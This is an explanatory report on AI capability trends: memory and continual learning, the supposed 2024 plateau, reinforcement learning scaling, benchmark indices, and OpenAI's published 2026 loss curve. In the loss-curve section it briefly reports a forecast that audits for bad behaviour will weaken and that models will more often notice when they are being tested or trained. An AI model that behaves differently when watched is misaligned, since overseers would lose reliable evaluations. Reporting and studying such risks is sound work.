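The objection about duration is more serious, because the model keeps nothing when the session ends, however well it could order the events a moment earlier. The essay *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A longer context window would only postpone the problem. A window of a million tokens holds about eleven novels the length of *Roger Ackroyd*, but an assistant that works all day for months will read far more than that.

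*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a score for this weakness. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each, based on a theory that underlies most human intelligence tests. One is long-term memory storage. In the sample questions for this ability, the model must summarise the ending of a draft novel it saw yesterday, or say what topic came up in a conversation the day before.

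| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Linking items, such as a name and a face (out of 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling stories, films and events (out of 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling exact text, lists and designs (out of 3) | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points overall but none in memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports only zeros for memory storage, but it re-analyses the same scores rather than testing the models again. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models.

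The zeros depend partly on what the team chose to count. A model could answer many of the sample questions if a user pasted yesterday's conversation into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion", in which a strength in working memory covers for a weakness in storage, and they apply the same term to searching an external store. Excluding both is reasonable in a definition modelled on the human mind, but it makes the score a poor guide to products that save and search their users' conversations.

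### Does lasting memory need a new method?

Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after training has ended, which is broader than memory for events. By 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who had sided with the believers in scale two years earlier, considered its absence the main obstacle to artificial general intelligence. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) summarises his analogy, in which a child tries to play the saxophone and fails, and the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to a different child. However many children take a turn, none will learn to play. Today's models start every session like the next child. According to *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded when the company launched GPT-5 that the model lacked several important things, including the ability to "continuously learn".

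The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use, but new training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Pink and colleagues trained models on books in 2024, they mixed in 3,500 unrelated examples so that the models would still follow instructions. Their results also suggest that ordinary training on a text can fail to teach a model the order of events. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning among several problems that scaling won't solve and that need fundamental research. It also claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, including planning and generalisation. That claim is much too strong, but the published evidence gives it some support on lasting learning after training.

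Others expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module whose parameters keep adjusting to new experience while the rest of the network stays fixed. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that most of what is missing for artificial general intelligence needs only business-as-usual research. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives even odds that a model will score at least 95 percent by the end of 2028. That score would require at least half the points for memory storage.

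A different reply is that a model may not need to change its parameters. It can reread a long record of its work, keep written notes and search old documents. People also rely on diaries and case files, and a doctor who checks a patient's notes isn't considered less capable for it. On this view, the model learns in context and its notes preserve what it has learned. A reader commenting on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, makes a related point, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that training a model and using it are parts of one continuous process.

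This reply works better for events than for skills. A note can record that a customer complained on Tuesday, and a model that finds the note can act on it much as someone who remembered the complaint would. It is hard to write down how to play the saxophone. People can also learn skills without remembering events, since many people with severe amnesia improve at a skill through practice but forget the lessons. Patel's saxophone analogy is therefore a strong argument that notes can't replace continual learning, but a weaker one that they can't replace episodic memory.

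Notes also have to be good enough to find and use. Earlier experiments found that in-context learning can get worse when a prompt contains hundreds of examples. Pasting in everything a model has done is therefore unlikely to work even when it fits in the prompt, so the system has to choose what to store and what to retrieve.

### Building a memory around the model

EM-LLM, an early attempt to borrow from human memory for this purpose, comes from Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, a study led by Huawei researchers. It works with an existing model and needs no further training. Psychologists think that people divide experience into events at moments when something unexpected happens. EM-LLM does this with text, starting a new event when

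$$-\ln P(x_t) > \mu + \gamma\sigma$$

The left side is the model's loss on the token $x_t$. On the right, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the spread of that loss over recent tokens, and $\gamma$ controls how surprising a token must be to mark an event boundary. A second step moves the boundaries so that each event contains closely related text.

EM-LLM stores the events outside the context window. For each new token, every layer retrieves the stored events most relevant to it. The system can also retrieve the events just before and after those, imitating the way people recall neighbouring items together. In podcast transcripts, the event boundaries that EM-LLM placed based on surprise were closer to those marked by human listeners than boundaries placed at fixed intervals were.

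EM-LLM, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 30.5 percent higher than a strong conventional search system on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. On most tasks it also outperformed the same model given the full text. It found a hidden passkey every time in texts of up to 5.1 million tokens, far more than the model could process at once.

The human-like parts of the design seem to explain only a little of EM-LLM's advantage over conventional search. Fountas and colleagues also compared EM-LLM with InfLLM, a similar system that cuts text into blocks of fixed size. Across five base models, the best version of EM-LLM beat InfLLM's average LongBench score by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Most of the advantage probably comes from letting each layer retrieve its own material, which both systems do.

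These tasks also mostly reward finding information rather than remembering when something happened. EM-LLM gives all retrieved text the same fixed position, which could make it harder for the model to tell which of two events came first. SORT would be a good test of this.

### Did any of this come from scale?

Model size explains little of what the memory experiments found. Recall-like attention developed in models more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, and a model with 8 billion parameters ordered passages about as well as human readers. Longer context windows let models apply these abilities to whole books, but ordinary training produced them. This supports the view that learning to predict text produces unplanned abilities, though it is weak evidence that models much larger than today's would remember in a new way.

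GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores of zero for memory storage don't settle whether scaling can produce episodic memory either. OpenAI's pretraining reportedly changed little between the two models, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of a much larger base model. A simpler reason for the zeros is that if nothing in a system changes when a session ends, the next session starts from the same state, whatever the size of the network.

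Scale could still matter if a larger model kept better track of order in its training text, which would fit Gwern's prediction that continual learning would emerge on its own. Of these studies, the SORT experiment on parameters comes closest to testing this. Its result was negative, but it used only two small models and presented the books in a way that hid much of their order. A fairer test would train base models of several sizes on the same new books, tell them where each chunk belongs in its book, and then ask about order without showing the text.

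Until someone finds such an effect, memory that lasts from one session to the next has to come from systems added to the model. Search and written notes already provide part of it, mostly a record of what happened and, with some care, the order of events. Published tests have not yet shown a memory that forms by itself, keeps the setting of each event and lasts. So on this point, the forecasters who expected models to remember events only within the context window have been right so far.

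## Did progress stall in 2024 and 2025?

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within a week that the next models from leading AI companies were improving less than the companies had hoped. One also reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scaling, thought the gains from pretraining had levelled off. The reports seemed to confirm what forecasters who expected a plateau had predicted. Over the following year, though, models became much better at mathematics and programming, mostly through methods that don't need a larger base model.

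### The reports of November 2024

Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an article from that week, quotes two of the reports at length. One, from The Information, was about Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. In May 2024, Sam Altman told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Some employees who had used or tested the finished model said it was better, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One of them said Orion was stronger at language tasks but might be no better than earlier models at programming. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and said that training on text written by models made Orion too much like the older ones.

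Reuters cited three unnamed sources for "delays and disappointing outcomes" at laboratories trying to beat GPT-4. Bloomberg, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost.

Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, did speak under his own name. But the word "plateaued" comes from Reuters' summary of his view, and his quoted words are vaguer. He called the 2010s the age of scaling, said everyone was now looking for the next thing, and added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Obsolete notes that his company had much less money than its rivals, so he stood to benefit if ideas mattered more than compute. Altman, who had the opposite interest, posted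 that "there is no wall".

No company published the loss, training compute or test scores of these models. The reports are good evidence that people inside the companies were disappointed, but they don't establish why. The scaling law might have failed, staff might have expected more than it implied, or a training run might have gone badly.

### How good was Orion?

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which let outsiders test it. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 105 for InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was therefore about half the gain from GPT-3's generation to GPT-4, which fits what the employees said.

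The smaller gain may also fit steady returns to scale. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole number in the GPT series. If the half number in GPT-4.5 stood for about ten times as much, we would expect half the gain. The comparison is rough because the 90 percent range for InstructGPT runs from 80 to 112 and OpenAI changed much besides compute. Still, it suggests that a smaller jump than the last one was weak evidence that scaling had stopped working.

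GPT-4.5's bigger problem was that reasoning models outscored it. It was the best model without long reasoning that Epoch AI had tested, but OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scored five points higher, and the much smaller o3-mini also beat it.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Every earlier model in the main series had used more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so the argument rests on estimates and on what made commercial sense at the time.

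Until about September 2024, companies typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they learned how to make reinforcement learning work well at a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and far cheaper, because post-training was such a small part of the total. The new methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of old-style post-training might be matched by one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of new-style post-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies from test to test.

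That explains why a smaller training run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and a large supply of suitable tasks, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

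Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The industry's largest training runs grew fivefold a year over the same period, but the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly the best. Even in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most new Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or less than about five times what GPT-4 took. Comparing the best model of 2023 with the best of early 2025 would therefore have shown little about what a hundredfold increase in pretraining does, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had tried one.

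Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of it must have gone to experiments, since even the most expensive training runs cost only hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How a model improves without growing

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests. It makes the steps in a model's successful attempts more likely. Over many problems, the model develops habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a method that isn't working.

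Many of these habits make the answers longer, and the length itself helps. A language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token, so writing more lets it use more computation on a hard problem with the same parameters. To give 37 × 48 immediately, it has to do the whole multiplication at once. If it first writes that 37 × 50 is 1,850, and then that it must subtract 74, it can use these results to reach 1,776 in easy steps.

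Extra computation also allows more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 96 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 30 attempts. It still has to identify the correct answer, so repeated sampling works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

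In a talk quoted by Obsolete, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules that a program can search through, so thinking time probably replaces much less extra size and training for most questions people ask a chatbot.

A few companies have released models with and without this training on the same base, which shows how much it adds:

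| Base model | Version without long working | Reasoning version | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 (December 2024) | 139.7 (January 2025, sold as R1) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 139.0 (July 2025) | 144.8 (July 2025) | 5.7 |

Epoch AI, the source of these scores, finds that the best models without long reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year. Changing only the post-training therefore added roughly a year's worth of progress. The table doesn't show how much of that gain came from what the models learned in reinforcement learning and how much came from writing more. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, studied this question for the first reasoning models. He found that the training gave a noticeable boost even when the answers stayed the same length, but that writing much longer answers, about 30 times as long in one example,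 contributed far more.

A company pays to train a model once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. When o1 first became available, OpenAI charged other companies six times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o, and o1 also used more tokens.

### Does reinforcement learning have a ceiling?

Pretraining had scaling laws from 2020, but for years nobody had an equivalent for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to look for one. They trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the share of unseen problems that the models solved. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

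$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. A hypothetical model that starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent and $B$ equal to 1, solves 24 percent of problems with a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$. Three further tenfold increases in compute raise that to 40 percent, then 56, then just under 60.

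The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half well. Many details of the method changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but others changed the ceiling.

Success rates had to level off eventually because they can't exceed 100 percent, but the ceilings were well below that, which is evidence for a plateau. However, each ceiling applies only to a particular method, base model and set of problems. When the team used a larger base model, the ceiling rose, and the larger model overtook the smaller one's final score with about a sixth of the compute. A company that gets close to the ceiling on one base model therefore has a reason to train a bigger one, so reinforcement learning doesn't make pretraining obsolete.

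Ord's objection is about money. From the charts that OpenAI published with o1, he estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to raise scores as much as 100 times as much working does. Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning cost almost nothing next to pretraining. That stops being true quite suddenly. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning starts at 1:

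| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total cost with pretraining | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely raises total training compute, but the third multiplies the total by more than five. xAI indicated that it had already reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025, having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI made a similar argument that September. It cited an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and thought this could not continue for much more than a year.

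One reply to Ord is that the price of a given result keeps falling. In July 2025 Alibaba's best open reasoning model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 144.8 on the ECI. Nine months later the company matched that score with a 35-billion-parameter model. If each level of ability soon becomes several times cheaper, companies can afford more reinforcement learning than a calculation at fixed prices suggests. Others argue that because companies made large gains in 2024 and 2025 with a method that used a small share of their compute, they may find another such method when this one gets expensive.

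Progress since then has not slowed as a simple version of Ord's argument would imply. That doesn't refute him, because the companies have also changed their pretraining and data, and the models of late 2026 benefit from those changes as well as from reinforcement learning. His arithmetic still holds for reinforcement learning alone, and it is a good reason not to assume that the gains of 2025 will continue at the same rate.

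### The index and the time horizon

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record has climbed by 14 points a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed that model at 169 points and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's 136.6 would have brought the record to only about 167 by then.

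The April 2024 date weakens the case that reasoning models caused the change, because o1 came out five months later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had already improved on earlier models before o1's release. But the fitted date may be too early. If scores jumped in September and the two fitted trend lines have to meet, the steeper line will tend to start before the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this by also testing curves that allow a jump. It fits eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checks how well each predicts later models. On three measures (the ECI, a combined index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizons), the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and other models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning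 puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, which is unlike the work companies train them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so a real change might not have shown up.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. Such a curve can be written as

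$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the model spends on it. By METR's figures as of February 2026, the horizons were:

| Model | Released | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 80% of the time |
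|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 1 hour 3 minutes |

METR originally found that models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete measured by how long people take, doubled every seven months. It later found that they had been doubling about every four months since 2024. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon for 50% success grew more than 200-fold, while the horizon for 80% success grew about 100-fold. Claude Opus 4.6 can do some very long tasks but still fails one in five that would take a person an hour.

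The table also shows no progress from March 2023 to March 2024. The ECI was similarly flat, with GPT-4 at 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, eleven months later, at 126.5. In June 2024 the Obsolete article predicted a smaller jump for the next generation of models, partly because its author had seen only marginal improvement since GPT-4. He was right about the past year, but by the time newspapers reported a slowdown that November, the ECI record had already risen 10 points in under seven months.

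All of these measures favour tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning also suits such tasks, so the measures may overstate how much faster models improved in general. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added longer and more open-ended work. The results were mixed, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

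### One speed-up per company

The industry's rate of progress can double without every company speeding up. In November 2026 nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by company and found that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, and the trend in the highest score followed whichever company was ahead at the time.

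Epoch AI's scores show roughly the same pattern. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, by 14 points in the next seven months, and by about 14 points a year from then until April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5.2. Because there are so few models, choosing a different starting point can change these rates considerably.

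The pattern matters because people disagree about what caused Anthropic's speed-up. METR spent time inside the company and estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI's help with the research caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, better models would speed up the work on their successors, and progress could keep accelerating.

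nostalgebraist suggests something more ordinary, that large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when they were not yet good enough to help much, so a similar break a year later doesn't obviously need them either. One difficulty is that Anthropic had a reasoning model by February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor. His explanation works only if the company made its really large increase in reinforcement learning some months after that.

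Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Further scores would help to settle the question. Anthropic's scores should follow a steeper but straight line if reinforcement learning gave a single boost, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but should curve upwards if AI is increasingly speeding up research.

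### In what sense was there a plateau?

AI systems kept improving in 2024 and 2025. They improved faster than before at mathematics and programming, and the flat year that people remembered had ended before newspapers wrote about it. There is too little evidence to say whether progress also sped up on work that needs judgement.

The amount of pretraining behind the best models did level off for a while. Raschka calls pretraining in this period "boring", and he thinks reinforcement learning drew attention away from it. gw calls the leveling off a failure by OpenAI to scale up, which sounds less like a choice. The two accounts are compatible, since a company disappointed by its large model will naturally put its effort into something that works better. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell slowly in these years, which fits both accounts.

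The reports of November 2024 were therefore probably right that a bigger base model had become a poor use of money. A dollar spent on reinforcement learning brought more improvement, and GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and soon outclassed. This doesn't show that the scaling law had broken. The returns on bigger base models had plateaued relative to the returns on reinforcement learning, and that plateau can end when reinforcement learning gets expensive too.

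Progress in 2024 and 2025 also doesn't show that pretraining alone would have kept producing new abilities, as some had expected. Most of the improvement came from adding a second method, reinforcement learning. Gwern had allowed for a second method in 2020, and Patel's believer had counted on one in 2023. By the end of 2025, no company had isolated the effect of scale by training a base model with 100 times GPT-4's compute and then giving it as much reinforcement learning as smaller competing models received.

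## What do the loss figures published in 2026 show?

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess from test scores and anonymous reports whether pretraining had stalled. Then Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan replied with a curve for Anthropic's models. Both curves fall, but OpenAI's is nearly flat for three years before it drops steeply in 2026, and people disagree about why.

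### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI computed the loss on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. Because the code is private, the training data is also unlikely to include copies from the web. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's, probably mainly because code is more predictable than prose. The rules of the programming language determine much of it, and the same names recur.

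A loss of $L$ means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-L}$, where "typically" refers to the geometric average:

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | 2.69 |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | 2.48 |
| 0.80 | 45% | 2.23 |
| 0.76 | 47% | 2.14 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 2.01 |
| 0.68 | 51% | 1.97 |

The rise from 40 to 47 percent over three and a half years understates the improvement on harder tokens, because the average includes many tokens that any decent model gets right, such as closing brackets. If 70 percent of the tokens were certain and all the loss came from the other 30 percent, the typical probability on those harder tokens would have risen from under 5 percent to about 8 percent, an improvement of two-thirds. Small gains also compound over longer passages. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical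 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

### Which abilities came at which loss

Pachocki thinks most methods used to build AI systems only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He therefore matched OpenAI's loss figures with what its models could do, and placed the recent mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that advances in reasoning and cybersecurity have also accompanied improvements in loss.

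Mathematics is the most striking case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) ask whether this was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics so far. They report that 63 percent of the results settle the whole problem and another 27 percent settle special cases. Ninety concern problems on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important in mathematics, and at least three are of Fields Medal standard. For 42 percent of the results, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within four days it had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal in mathematics at this level.

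These results are strong evidence against the idea that better prediction only improves recall, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Counterexamples make up only 21 percent of OpenAI's 372 results, so the models weren't mainly searching for them.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the lower loss. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens of work. A model that can work productively at that length has had a lot of reinforcement learning, which the loss figures don't cover. The suddenness is also weak evidence of a threshold near 0.76. A model either solves an open problem or doesn't, so steadily rising reliability on each step of a long proof can look like a sudden jump, as it could on the exact-match tests of 2022. The model was still far from reliable in October, when it produced results on only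 about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it.

Abilities were also matched to losses in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point when he remarked, in a comment reprinted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. With 13 models from one company, almost any ability that arrived late will line up with a low loss, but it will line up equally well with a late date or with more reinforcement learning.

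Predictions about models that don't exist yet would be better evidence, and Pachocki has made some. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level a model would be about as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki adds that he doesn't know what the capabilities will be and that nobody may be testing for them yet. Because he names no specific ability, his prediction is hard to prove wrong, a weakness Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also found in the strong scaling hypothesis.

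Two of his other expectations are easier to check. He thinks the main methods of auditing models for bad behaviour will work less well in that window, and models will more often notice when someone is testing or training them. According to Lorica, he also thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If the loss reaches 0.68 and neither happens, his account will look much weaker.

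### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data and estimated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. They left out an unreleased model on OpenAI's chart, which has an even lower loss according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

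Each line is based on few models, so the sevenfold ratio between the two rates is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend, so the change is large even at the low end.

A line through all the models also hides a temporary drop in loss before the break. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, but GPT-4.5, released between them in February 2025, did about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. GPT-4.5, which had disappointed OpenAI's staff, was the only much bigger base model the company released in those years. The loss went back up when OpenAI returned to smaller base models.

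This counts against the view that the flat years showed the scaling law had failed. It doesn't prove that the law held, because OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5, so nobody outside the company can work out what loss the law predicted for it.

### Why did the loss start to fall faster?

gw, who says that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, thinks the company then caught up by using the chips and ideas it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw then estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves time for a couple of overlapping runs, each larger than the last.

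A rough calculation supports this. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 implies that cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much compute. The compute used in the industry's largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, so a 37-fold increase would take a little over two years, and OpenAI had more than three years after GPT-4. The 2020 exponent came from web pages and assumes that the loss can fall to zero, so the 37-fold estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, it looks like ordinary scaling could have produced the total fall since GPT-4. Only the timing is odd, and a backlog would explain it.

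If GPT-4.5's loss was as low as GPT-5.5's, OpenAI scaled up successfully at least once during those two years, and "failed" may be too strong a word for what was partly a commercial decision.

Better algorithms could have the same effect on the curve, by letting a company reach a lower loss with the compute it already has. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a member of METR's staff who thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, more than growth in compute does. This overlaps with gw's explanation, because the two years of research that went into Spud presumably included better algorithms. The important question is whether the company released accumulated improvements all at once or now finds improvements faster than before.

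It might find them faster because AI is helping with the research. METR attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to such help, and the steep part of OpenAI's curve falls in a year when coding agents had become good enough to contribute. But the timing fits gw's account just as well. Brockman's two years of work began in about early 2024, when agents were of little use, so AI can't have done much of the earlier part.

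These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If the steep decline came from a backlog, the loss should go back to falling at whatever rate new chips and ideas allow once the backlog runs out. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the decline should stay steep or get steeper, at least until the loss gets close to its floor. The curve so far isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it contains only one break and less than a year of data after it. The plot of loss against training compute that Raschka asked for would be more informative. If the 2026 models lie on the same line as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI mainly added compute. If they lie well below it, the company has learned to train more efficiently.

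### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord, who had questioned the economics of reinforcement learning, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. A small sample makes the level of the loss uncertain but is less likely to create a sudden change of slope, because every model predicted the same text and an unusually hard file would have raised all their losses.

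Ord also objects that OpenAI measured the loss on code, which companies have emphasized more in training their recent models. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it has learned nothing else, so part of the drop in loss could come from a change in the training mixture. Raschka himself expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in that mixture.

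Ivanov gives some evidence on this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. He measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of text. This is reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's curve depends on the choice of text. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and size differences that large should make the bigger models better at every kind of text. A single company could still have shifted towards code in early 2026 and produced a drop in loss that wouldn't appear on web text.

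A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may also distort the loss figures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which OpenAI increased to about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file has fewer of them and each one is harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, enough to cancel two years of progress at the earlier rate. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Without a correction, the figures would understate progress in the flat years after GPT-4. The drop in 2026 would be unaffected unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again.

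### Anthropic's curve

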